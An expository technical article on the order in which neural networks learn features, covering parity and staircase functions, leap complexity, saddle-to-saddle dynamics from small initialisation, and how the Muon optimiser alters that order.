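Suppose each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A parity function is the product of some of these numbers. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ is +1 if an even number of the three are −1, and −1 otherwise. No two parity functions are correlated, and every function of these inputs is a weighted sum of parity functions.

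The random starting weights of a fully connected network favour no input over another. In the limit of infinite width, its kernel depends only on the inner product of two examples. It therefore stays the same if we reorder the numbers in both examples, or flip the sign of the same number in both. The second symmetry makes every parity function an eigenfunction, and the first gives all products of $k$ inputs the same eigenvalue. If we scale the inputs to have variance $1/d$, this eigenvalue is roughly

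$$\lambda_k\approx\frac{c_k}{d^k},$$

which is the eigenvalue formula for polynomials with all the variances equal. With 100 inputs, each extra factor in the product makes the eigenvalue about 100 times smaller, on top of any fall in the coefficient $c_k$.

Equal eigenvalues also set a minimum number of examples. A theorem by Simon, Dickens and colleagues shows that the learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions add up to the number of examples. There are 161,700 ways to choose three inputs out of 100, and the products of these inputs all have the same learnability, so a learnability of 0.9 requires at least 146,000 examples. For products of four inputs, the minimum is 3.5 million. For products of $k$ inputs out of $d$, with $k$ fixed, the minimum grows as $d^k$.

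Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved that every kernel needs on the order of $d^k$ examples to learn a product of $k$ of the $d$ inputs, if the same kernel has to work for any choice of those $k$ inputs. The same bound holds for sums of products, where $k$ is the number of inputs in the longest product.

Parities are also hard for networks that learn features. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) points out that a parity is uncorrelated with every smaller group of its inputs, so a network has to identify all the inputs to make any progress. For example, knowing $x_1$ and $x_2$ does not help predict $x_1x_2x_3$.

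### How one term leads to the next

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared the product of ten inputs, $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$, with the sum

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}.$$

Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer ResNet on two targets, with 30 inputs and identical settings. The first, which they call a staircase, was a sum of increasingly long products, ending with a product of ten inputs. The second was that ten-input product alone. The network learned the sum almost perfectly, including the final product, and it learned the terms from shortest to longest. It made no progress when trained on the product alone.

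The three-step staircase $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ shows how this works. Take one hidden neuron, which computes $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ for some smooth function $\sigma$, with starting weights of about $1/\sqrt d$. While the network's output is still close to zero, gradient descent changes the weight $w_i$ at a rate proportional to the average of $f(x)\,x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$, where $f$ is the target. We can expand $\sigma'$ as a power series and keep only the largest contribution to each weight. Leaving out constants, this gives

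$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}\approx 1,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}\approx w_1,\qquad \frac{dw_3}{dt}\approx w_1w_2.$$

The first rate comes from the term $x_1$, since $x_1\cdot x_1=1$. The second comes from $x_1x_2$. Multiplying this term by $x_2$ leaves $x_1$, which correlates with the neuron's response only to the extent that $w_1$ has grown. Similarly, multiplying $x_1x_2x_3$ by $x_3$ leaves $x_1x_2$, which correlates with the response in proportion to $w_1w_2$.

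If the weights start near zero, they grow at first as $t$, $t^2/2$ and $t^4/8$. At $t = 0.5$ they are about 0.5, 0.125 and 0.008. The first weight grows immediately, the second grows because the first has grown, and the third grows because the first two have. Weights on inputs outside the target stay small. Once the neurons respond to the right inputs, the output weights can combine them into the three terms.

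For $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, the equations become

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}\approx w_2w_3,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}\approx w_1w_3,\qquad \frac{dw_3}{dt}\approx w_1w_2.$$

All three weights start at about $1/\sqrt d$, so each initially grows at a rate of about $1/d$. With 100 inputs, that is a hundredth of the rate at which $w_1$ grows in the staircase. If all three start at the same positive value $w_0$, each equals $w_0/(1-w_0t)$ at time $t$, which barely changes for a long time and then grows rapidly as $t$ approaches $1/w_0=\sqrt d$.

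The difference is larger when we count steps. Each step of online gradient descent uses one fresh example, so its estimate of the direction to move in is very noisy. When the signal is weaker, the steps have to be smaller for the noise to average out. For the staircase, steps of length about $1/d$ are small enough, so training takes on the order of $d$ steps. For the isolated product, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, use steps of length about $d^{-3/2}$, so covering a time of $\sqrt d$ takes about $d^2$ steps.

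A hint can help a network learn a parity, much as a lower-degree term does in a staircase function. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one input of a three-input parity leaves a two-input parity, which a network can learn from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$.

### The leap

The original staircase property requires that, for every product of two or more inputs in the target, the target also contains a product with exactly one of those inputs removed. The merged-staircase property of 2022 is looser and requires only that we can order the terms so that each one introduces at most one new input. The target $x_1+x_1x_2+x_2x_3$ has the merged-staircase property but not the original one, because neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ appears alone. The target $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ has neither, because its second term introduces two new inputs.

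Leap complexity, defined in the 2023 paper, measures how large these jumps are. Order the terms so that the largest number of new inputs in any one term is as small as possible. That number is the leap. It is 1 for a staircase, 2 for $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ and $k$ for an isolated product of $k$ inputs. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online gradient descent learns a target with leap $L$ in about

$$d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

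steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Leaps of 1 and 2 therefore both take about $d$ steps.

The leap extends an earlier measure, the information exponent, which Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced for targets that depend on a single direction in the data. For Gaussian data, it is the lowest degree among the target's Hermite polynomials, not counting the constant. The polynomial $h_3(z)$ has an information exponent of 3 and takes about $d^2$ steps to learn, while $h_1(z)+h_3(z)$ has an exponent of 1 and takes about $d$. A kernel needs about $d^3$ examples for either. When Abbe and colleagues trained five-layer ResNets on the two targets with 500 inputs, the loss stayed on a plateau for $h_3(z)$ but not for $h_1(z)+h_3(z)$.

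### The reversal

A kernel needs on the order of $d^4$ examples to learn the four-step staircase $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$, because its longest term has four inputs, and $d^3$ to learn the isolated product $x_1x_2x_3$. By the leap rule, a network takes about $d$ training steps to learn the staircase and about $d^2$ to learn the product. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, the staircase therefore requires 100 times as many examples as the product for the kernel, but one hundredth as many for the network.

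The table adds three targets that all contain the same product of six inputs. Each training step uses one new example, so both columns are measured in examples.

| Target | Kernel | Network, by the leap rule |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | $d^3$ | $d^2$ |
| Four-step staircase | $d^4$ | $d$ |
| $x_1\cdots x_6$ | $d^6$ | $d^5$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3+x_1\cdots x_6$ | $d^6$ | $d^2$ |
| Six-step staircase | $d^6$ | $d$ |

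The kernel and the network can learn functions in exactly opposite orders. Across $x_1\cdots x_5$, $x_1x_2+x_1\cdots x_6$, $x_1+x_1\cdots x_4+x_1\cdots x_7$ and an eight-step staircase, in that order, the kernel's exponents rise from 5 to 8 while the network's fall from 4 to 1, so the rank correlation is −1.

The four-step staircase is harder for the kernel than $x_1x_2x_3$ only if learning a function means removing nearly all the error. Each of the staircase's four terms accounts for a quarter of its squared size, so a kernel can remove half the error with about $d^2$ examples, fewer than it needs for $x_1x_2x_3$. It needs $d^4$ examples only when the required accuracy can't be reached without the last term.

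The alignment score orders this pair correctly, but for the wrong reason. The staircase's alignment is about $c_1/(4d)$, because the term $x_1$ dominates the average, while the product's is about $c_3/d^3$. The target $x_1+x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ has a higher alignment than either, about $c_1/(2d)$, but its easy term shares no inputs with its hard one, so it has leap 5 and takes about $d^4$ steps to learn. A high alignment shows that a target has an easy part, but not whether learning that part helps the network learn the rest.

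### What the theorems cover

This reversal has been proved in at least one setting. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues studied two-layer networks trained on fresh batches in the mean-field regime, a form of feature learning in very wide networks. They proved that such a network can learn any staircase of fixed length from a number of examples proportional to $d$, but that this many examples is not enough for targets without the merged-staircase property. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ lacks this property, so it needs more examples than the four-step staircase, the opposite of the kernel's order. The equations above explain why the product needs more. As the number of inputs grows, the starting weights shrink to zero, and when all three weights are zero, their rates of change are zero too.

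The positive result is weaker for merged staircases in general. It must exclude certain symmetrical targets, such as $x_1+x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_4$. Swapping $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$ leaves this target unchanged, so the network cannot learn to treat $x_1x_3$ differently from $x_2x_3$. Almost any change to the coefficients removes the problem. The proof also assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other, and its main version uses neurons that raise their input to the power $2^{8P}$, where $P$ is the number of relevant inputs. This power is about 17 million for three relevant inputs.

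The exponents in the leap rule are less certain, because the rule is a conjecture for fully connected networks with ordinary training. The 2023 paper proves a version for two-layer networks on Gaussian data, trained one layer at a time with a cap on the size of the weights. The proof covers single products and sums of nested products in which each term adds at least two inputs. A separate lower bound of order $d^L$ for ±1 inputs applies to algorithms that learn only from noisy correlations with the label, and online gradient descent is not quite such an algorithm. The 2021 theorem covers a more artificial case, a sparse network of squaring neurons trained one neuron at a time. Kumar and Haupt (2025) write in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* that proving such stage-by-stage learning over the whole of training is an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

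The leap also measures only how hard it is to find the relevant inputs. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a target with linear terms that reveal all its inputs at once, plus a product of many of those inputs. Its leap is 1, but the product may still be hard for a network to compute even after it has found the relevant inputs. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) therefore also counts how many earlier terms a new term combines.

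### Measured learning curves

Ordinary training has followed the leap rule well in small experiments. In the most demanding one, Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 300 neurons on

$$x_1+x_1\cdots x_5+x_1\cdots x_9+x_1\cdots x_{14}$$

with 100 inputs. They trained both layers together with a constant step size, unlike in their proof. The network learned the four terms after roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps, as the rule predicts for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The last figure is about 100 million steps. A kernel would need a number of examples comparable to the number of possible fourteen-input products, about $4\times10^{16}$.

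The 2022 experiments tracked each term of a four-step staircase separately, again with 100 inputs. Over ten runs, a network with 100 neurons learned the terms from shortest to longest, and its progress closely matched the theory for infinitely many inputs and neurons.

Functions with a small leap were not always easy to fit. In the 2023 experiments by Abbe and colleagues, a two-layer network trained on a three-step staircase of Gaussian inputs quickly found the three relevant inputs but struggled to fit the terms. A five-layer network fit them faster, and the reason remains an open question in their paper.

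*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared fully connected networks with Transformers on isolated parities. Each target was the product of half the available bits, so going from 10 bits to 20 increases the number of possible targets from 252 to 184,756. Longer parities were harder for both types of network. A Transformer twice as wide, trained on 30 times as many distinct examples for twice as many steps, did worse than the smaller one. Its accuracy was also low on the training set, which suggests slow training rather than overfitting. When a network sees the same examples many times, a task's difficulty can look different depending on whether it is measured in examples or in training steps.

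### Other training procedures can change the order

The leap rule assumes squared error and a fresh example at every step. Other procedures can find the relevant directions sooner by, in effect, transforming the labels. For instance, a label equal to $h_3(z)$ is uncorrelated with $z$, but cubing the label makes it correlated with $z$.

Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, built a new measure on this idea for multi-index functions, which depend on only a few unknown directions in Gaussian data. At each stage, the generative leap is the lowest degree of polynomial in the remaining directions that correlates with some function of the label and the directions already found. Damian and colleagues proved that a broad class of algorithms needs about $d^{\max(1,\,k^*/2)}$ examples, where $k^*$ is the largest of these values. They also proved that a specialised algorithm they designed,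 which isn't a neural network, needs only about this many.

The generative leap is never larger than the ordinary leap, and for polynomials it is at most 2. On Gaussian data, both $z_1z_2z_3$ and the four-step staircase therefore need only about $d$ examples, so their exponents no longer differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that two-layer networks can learn most polynomials of fixed degree from about $d$ examples. Their training method takes many steps on the first layer before fitting the second, and relies on the loss function to transform the labels. The proof excludes targets with directions that the network can detect only after finding others, which is the defining feature of a staircase.

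Transforming the label doesn't help with a single parity of ±1 inputs. The label takes only two values, so any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label and creates no new correlations. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing examples lowers the number needed to $d^{\max(L/2,\,1)}$. That would be $d^{1.5}$ for $x_1x_2x_3$ and $d$ for the staircase, so the staircase would still be easier.

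### Tasks alone and in combination

The leap rule and the kernel agree on the order of isolated products. A single product of $k$ inputs has a leap of $k$, so the kernel needs about $d^k$ examples and the network about $d^{k-1}$ (or $d$ if $k$ is 1). Neither number falls as $k$ increases, so a reversal requires at least one target with several terms. The reversal therefore doesn't contradict the results of Karkada and colleagues, whose targets were all single polynomials. Their data also varied more in some directions than others, which gives a network information about which directions matter. The leap rule doesn't account for this information.

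Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, connect the two cases with a simplified model that can learn features. It has one adjustable strength $a_i$ for each direction in the data and one output weight $b$ for each term. For the two-step staircase $z_1+z_1z_2$, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(1-\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,a_1b_1\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(1-\sqrt{\lambda_{12}}\,a_1a_2b_{12}\big)^2,$$

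where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_{12}$ are the eigenvalues that the formula for polynomials assigns to the two terms. Keeping the strengths $a_i$ fixed turns the model back into a kernel. When they can change, learning the first term increases $a_1$, which also appears in the second term and speeds up its learning. For a single quadratic term, the model predicts a training time proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, the same power that Karkada and colleagues had measured.

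The model's loss curves roughly matched those of real two-layer networks on staircases of up to three terms, with drops at about the right times. The model is less accurate when neurons specialise strongly in different inputs, because it has no separate neurons.

The same effect appears in functions that do not look like staircases. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies a target that is the sum of two ReLU neurons pointing in different directions. A network trained on this target first learns the direction halfway between the two neurons, which has a leap of 1. It later learns the direction that separates them, which has a leap of 2.

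A task's difficulty can therefore depend on what else the network is learning. The product $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ takes about $d^3$ training steps to learn alone and about $d$ as the last step of a staircase, but its kernel eigenvalue is the same. If one network learns a four-step staircase on the first four inputs together with the separate product $x_5x_6x_7$, the kernel predicts that it will learn $x_5x_6x_7$ before $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, while the leap rule predicts the reverse. A ranking that scores each task separately will miss this unless it accounts for the simpler tasks that lead up to each one.

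The total loss may not reveal the order either. In an experiment with many parity tasks of different frequencies, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) found that the loss on each task dropped sharply at its own time. The drop in the total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical drop for one task, so only testing each task separately could show which came first.

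## Networks started from very small weights, which learn one feature at a time

In a staircase function, learning one term speeds up the next, and a kernel with fixed eigenvalues can't reproduce this. Simplified models of networks that start from very small weights can, because they keep the multiplication between layers of weights that linearisation removes. The loss of such a network often stays flat for a long time, drops sharply as the network learns a new feature, and goes flat again. The order in which these models learn features depends partly on how much each feature contributes to the target, whereas in the lazy speed law that contribution has no effect on relative speed.

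### Why strong components come first

The oldest of these models is the deep linear network, whose output is linear in its input but not in its weights. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how it trains.

A linear task with many inputs and outputs splits into components, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. The strength $s$ of a component is the size of the correlation between its two patterns. (These are the singular values of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs.) Suppose every input direction has variance 1, and a component has one weight $a$ in the first layer and one weight $b$ in the second. The network multiplies the component by $u=ab$ and should multiply it by $s$. Gradient descent on half the squared error gives

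$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so if both are tiny, neither can grow quickly. If they start equal, they stay equal, and

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u).$$

While $u$ is small it grows exponentially at the rate $2s$. From a starting value $u_0$, it reaches a fraction $q$ of its final value at time

$$t=\frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}\right).$$

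The logarithm changes little with $s$, so the learning time is roughly proportional to $1/s$.

If two components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at $u_0=0.0001$, the network has learned 10% of the strong component at time 1.05 and 90% at time 1.60. By then the weak component has reached only about 0.2% of its final value. It reaches 10% at time 3.51 and 90% at time 5.70, so it takes 3.6 times as long as the strong component to reach 90%. This ratio approaches 4 as the starting weights shrink.

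With a single layer of weights, the equation would be $du/dt=s-u$, and both components would reach 90% at time 2.3. A target four times as large produces a gradient four times as large, but the weight also has to grow four times as much. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) compares one-layer and two-layer linear models while varying the weight of the weakest component. In both, learning time was close to inversely proportional to the rate that theory predicts.

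### How strength can reverse the lazy order

Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If a direction has variance $\gamma$ and the target multiplies it by $\beta$, the component's strength is $s=\gamma\beta$. Learning time is proportional to $1/\gamma$ with one layer but roughly to $1/(\gamma\beta)$ with two, so the two models can disagree about the order:

| Component | Variance $\gamma$ | Multiplier $\beta$ | Time to 90%, one layer | Time to 90%, two layers |
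|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| B | 0.25 | 8 | 9.2 | 3.4 |

This also helps explain the square-root law that Karkada and colleagues measured for networks that learn features. Their targets all had an average square of 1. For a linear function of one direction, this means $\gamma\beta^2=1$, so the function's strength is $\gamma\beta=\sqrt\gamma$. The kernel's eigenvalue $\lambda$ for that function is proportional to $\gamma$, so the learning time is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. The same reasoning suggests that the match between eigenvalues and training times depended on every target having the same size.

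Rahaman and colleagues used sine waves of different amplitudes. If the eigenvalues fall as the inverse square of the frequency, $\sqrt\lambda$ is ten times smaller at frequency 50 than at frequency 5, so making the frequency-50 wave ten times larger than the frequency-5 wave should roughly equalise their strengths. The network still learned the low frequencies first, which is closer to the lazy law, though a rule for linear networks may not apply to a six-layer ReLU network.

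### From random weights to separate steps

The derivation assumes that the starting weights already line up with the components, which random weights don't. In *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning in deep linear networks*, Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) found that randomly started networks behave much like aligned ones after a delay in which the weights line up. The delay is longer in deeper networks.

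The weights line up because the strongest component outgrows the others. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proved that when the weights along the strongest component have grown from a small size $\varepsilon$ to about 1, those along the next component have only reached about $\varepsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the strengths of the two components. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is about 0.03 if the second component is half as strong as the first, but about 0.5 if it is 90% as strong. The network therefore learns components of similar strength almost together, unless the starting weights are extremely small.

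The flat stretches in the loss occur near saddle points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Setting all the weights to zero gives one such point, because neither $a$ nor $b$ can grow while the other is zero. Once the network has learned the strongest component, the remaining weights are still close to zero, so the network is near another saddle point. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning.

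### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned the pattern into an algorithm for two-layer networks, including nonlinear ones. It divides the hidden neurons into active ones, which contribute to the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny. All neurons begin dormant. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the residual, which is the target minus the output of the active neurons.
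2. Let each dormant neuron turn its weights in the direction that most increases its utility, the average product of its output and the residual. Keep a running total of each neuron's utility over time.
3. When a neuron's total reaches a threshold set by its starting size, make that neuron active. This is the jump.
4. Train all the active neurons together until the loss stops falling.

Neurons influence one another only through the residual, and dormant neurons are too small to affect it, so they can be treated separately. A tiny neuron also changes direction much faster than it grows, so it usually reaches a useful direction before it jumps. In the two-layer linear network, the highest utility for a component of strength $s$ is $s/2$, and a neuron aligned with the component grows as $e^{st}$. From a starting size of 0.01, the neuron reaches size 1 at time $\ln(100)/s$, which is 1.15 for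 a strength of 4 and 4.6 for a strength of 1.

Step 4 distinguishes this algorithm from a fixed ranking. Suppose the target is $x_1+0.5x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ are independent inputs with variance 1. A third input, $x_2$, also has variance 1, and its correlation is 0.8 with $x_1$ and zero with $x_3$. The covariances of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ with the target are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so a ranking made before training would put $x_2$ second. But once the neuron for $x_1$ has jumped and the network has fitted $x_1$, the residual is $0.5x_3$, which is uncorrelated with $x_2$. The neuron for $x_2$ therefore stops growing, and the network learns $x_3$ next.

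This example uses a diagonal linear network, in which every input has its own pair of weights. This is the only case in which Kunin and colleagues proved that their algorithm gives the right sequence of jumps. They showed that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, the algorithm's jumps and their timing converge to those of an earlier algorithm by Pesme and Flammarion, which was already known to describe gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps). For fully connected linear networks, they offer a conjecture that fits their simulations well. There is no general proof, and the framework covers only two-layer networks. They also note that practical loss curves often show no visible steps, though such curves may consist of many small steps that blur together.

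### Modular addition

The most detailed nonlinear test uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With 20 numbers, 15 + 8 gives 3. Kunin and colleagues represented each number $n$ by a fixed list of 20 values, the template, shifted $n$ places. From the shifted lists for $a$ and $b$, the network had to produce the list for $a+b$. It had 18 hidden neurons, each squaring its input.

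The template was a sum of three cosine waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. A Fourier coefficient measures how much of a wave a list contains. The theory predicts that the network learns the waves in decreasing order of coefficient, because the best utility a neuron can reach is proportional to the cube of the coefficient. Halving the coefficient cuts the utility to an eighth. Once the network has learned a wave, it drops out of the residual, and the remaining dormant neurons learn the wave with the next largest coefficient.

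Training followed this order. When Kunin and colleagues ran the algorithm from the same starting weights as the network, the predicted growth of each wave closely matched the measured growth. The neurons also split into groups that each specialised in one frequency. By their formula, learning a wave reduces the loss in proportion to the square of its coefficient, so the three waves account for 76%, 19% and 5% of the initial loss. Most of the improvement therefore comes before the network learns the last two waves.

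The theory for this task makes the simplifying assumption that a whole group of neurons jumps together instead of one at a time. The clear order also depended on the choice of template. Earlier studies of modular addition mostly used a template with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Its coefficients are the same size for every frequency, so their sizes can't determine which frequency the network learns first.

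The same algorithm also reproduces the behaviour of a simplified transformer without nonlinear neurons. The transformer must infer a linear rule from example pairs in its input and apply it to a new case. It learns the directions of the input data in order of decreasing variance. Utility is proportional to the strength of a component in a linear network, the square of the variance in this transformer, and the cube of the Fourier coefficients in modular addition. As with the polynomials of Karkada and colleagues, the spacing between features varies across settings much more than the rule for their order does.

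### What "simple" means in different architectures

People often describe this behaviour as learning simple functions before complicated ones. Zhang and colleagues call a function simple if the network can express it with few effective units, so which functions are simple depends on the architecture. The units are hidden neurons in a fully connected network, filters in a convolutional network, and attention heads in a transformer, which combine information from different positions in the input. For a network of ReLU neurons with one-dimensional inputs, a simple function has few kinks.

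Their explanation starts from the fact that a wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one. If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one neuron. In many architectures, a neuron with zero weights also stays at zero. When training can no longer improve the narrow network, its gradient is zero, and so is the gradient of the equivalent wide network, which is usually at a saddle point. During training, the wide network passes close to a series of these saddle points, adding one or a few effective units each time.

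Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why new units arrive separately. In linear networks, the cause is the data, whose components grow at different rates depending on their strength. In networks whose units are quadratic in their first-layer weights, the random starting values also matter. In a simple case, two weights obey $dv/dt=v^2$ and start at 0.01 and 0.008. The first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at about 0.04, so an initial lead of 25% has become a factor of 26. With exponential growth at equal rates, the lead would have stayed at 25%.

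They tested this by making all the components equally strong. In a linear network, every plateau disappeared except the one at the start, and the network learned all the components at once. In a simplified transformer whose attention heads behave quadratically, the plateaus became shorter but remained, so steps in a loss curve don't prove that the data contain features of different difficulty. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus, because with more random starting values, the gaps between the largest ones are smaller. Adding neurons to the linear network had little effect.

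Exponentially falling loss usually suggests lazy training, but Zhang and colleagues produced it in a linear network that was learning features, by starting the network with large weights that already had the right number of effective units. Step-by-step learning also generally disappears when the starting weights are large and random. Step-by-step learning is probably not a general feature of tanh networks, because several tanh neurons pointing in the same direction don't keep behaving like a single neuron.

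The theorems about how units grow apply to two-layer networks, although deeper networks showed similar steps in simulations. Kumar and Haupt proved a related result for deep networks near certain saddle points, where the small weights stay small for a long time while their direction converges. They used this result to design a training method that starts with one neuron per layer and adds more during training.

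### The first drop in a deep network

Theory for deep networks has made the most progress on the first saddle point. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that the best direction for a ReLU network to leave this point is close to low-rank in the deeper layers, so the weights grow mostly along one pattern. In layer $\ell$, the direction's largest singular value is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other, which is a factor of 2 in the sixteenth layer.

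Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts for networks with smooth neurons and a single output. They started the first $r$ layers with weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the rest at ordinary size. A chain with one weight per layer shows the main idea. If the small weights all equal $w$, the gradient for each contains the product of the other $r-1$, so

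$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\Gamma\,w^{\,r-1},\qquad \Gamma=\big\|\mathbb{E}[y\,x]\big\|.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the length of the average of target times input, and plays the part that $s$ played in the two-layer network. Solving the equation gives the following times, in units of $1/\Gamma$ and ignoring constants:

| Small layers $r$ | Time to leave the first plateau | For $\varepsilon=0.01$ | For $\varepsilon=0.001$ |
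|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | $1/\varepsilon$ | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Rawal and DeWeese proved that the same pattern holds for full networks. The total depth changes only the constants. For tasks that are otherwise comparable, the plateau's duration is proportional to $1/\Gamma$, so the network starts to make progress sooner on tasks with larger $\Gamma$.

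Anyone can compute $\Gamma$ from the training data before training. For two equally common classes with labels of ±1, it is half the distance between the class means. This fits the finding of Refinetti and colleagues that networks use class means first. Rawal and DeWeese set the formula's unknown constant using one MNIST condition. The formula then closely predicted the escape times for other targets and starting sizes on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The predictions also held for ordinary gradient descent in small batches.

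During this first escape, however, a network with one output learns only a single average direction, even if the target contains several nonlinear features. Its overlaps with all the features grow together in fixed proportions, rather than one at a time, and features that point in opposing directions partly cancel. Across 18 artificial conditions, $\Gamma$ predicted the escape time with an average error of 0.8%, whereas adding up the separate strengths of the features gave an error of 49%. To learn components separately in this early phase, a network needs several outputs, so that the correlations form a matrix with several directions.

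The ranking has two other limits. When $\Gamma$ is large, the network leaves the plateau early, but the linear part it learns at that point may account for only a small share of the target. The theory doesn't apply when $\Gamma$ is zero, as it is for a parity of two or more inputs.

### How the optimiser changes the order

All these results assume gradient descent, but developers usually train large models with other optimisers. Muon is an increasingly popular one, which DeepSeek used for its V4 language model. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines how Muon affects the learning order.

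An optimiser turns gradients into changes in the weights. The gradient for a layer is a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly it pushes the weights along each pattern. The optimiser Muon makes all the nonzero singular values of the update about 1, so weak patterns get about the same push as strong ones. For the theory, Dragutinović and colleagues used Spectral GD, an idealised version that makes the nonzero singular values exactly equal and leaves out momentum (carrying over part of the previous update).

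In the two-layer linear network, the weights $a$ and $b$ of every component then grow at the same constant speed. Starting near zero, $u=ab$ grows as $t^2$ and reaches $s$ at time $\sqrt s$, so the weaker components finish first. For the earlier strengths of 4 and 1, the three ways of training give three different orders:

| Training | Time to 90%, strength 4 | Time to 90%, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
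| One layer, gradient descent | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Two layers, gradient descent | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| Two layers, Spectral GD | 1.9 | 0.95 |

Only the comparison within each row matters, since the time units depend on the learning rate. Under Spectral GD, both components have the same $u$ until the weak one reaches its final value, so the weak one is learned first only if "learned" means reaching a given fraction of a component's own final value.

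Spectral GD doesn't always favour weak features. Dragutinović and colleagues also analysed the simplified transformer that infers a linear rule from examples. With spectral GD, its time to learn a direction with variance $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$, so it still learns high-variance directions first, but the gaps are much smaller than with gradient descent. A direction with half the variance takes only 1.26 times as long to learn, whereas the utility in Kunin and colleagues' analysis implies about four times as long with gradient descent.

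Dragutinović and colleagues then tested the full Muon optimiser on a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits. Every image of a digit had one bright pixel in a position unique to that digit, so the network could classify an image by its shape or by the pixel. To see which it used, they tested it on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. With SGD, the standard form of gradient descent on small batches, the network relied on shape for much longer than with Muon. It still favoured shape at the end of training, whereas the network trained with Muon favoured the pixel.

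The comparison used each optimizer's highest accuracy, at any point in training, on ordinary digits without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. The linear theory suggests this pattern, because SGD concentrates on the stronger feature, and a bright enough pixel is stronger than the digit's shape.

Two other experiments tested whether a network learns structure shared by several tasks. In one, a linear network had seven input channels and seven output channels joined by a common 64-by-64 layer. Each input channel had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to translate each number into one of four output vectors, which were the same on every channel. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output channels. With SGD, the network gave the correct outputs for all 49. With Spectral GD, it fitted the 14 training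 pairings just as well but did poorly on the other 35. The common layer had a rank of about 4 after SGD, matching the four numbers, and a much higher effective rank after Spectral GD.

The other experiment trained a two-layer transformer, with two attention heads in each layer, to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. A step of 3, for example, gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. The training data included steps of 1 and 3 in both directions, but only 2 and not −2. The transformer trained with SGD handled −2 nearly as well as 2, while the one trained with Muon did badly on −2. The SGD-trained transformer relied mainly on one head, whereas the Muon-trained one used both more equally.

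Dragutinović and colleagues attribute these failures to the loss of a built-in curriculum. Learning the strongest shared pattern first gives later tasks something to build on, much as the first term of a staircase does. Presenting the training data in a helpful order did not fix Muon's performance, but controlling the order in which the weights learned helped. All the tasks were small and designed to expose the problem, so they don't show how much it matters in a large language model. Researchers can't easily run the comparison at that scale, because nobody yet knows how to train such models stably with SGD.

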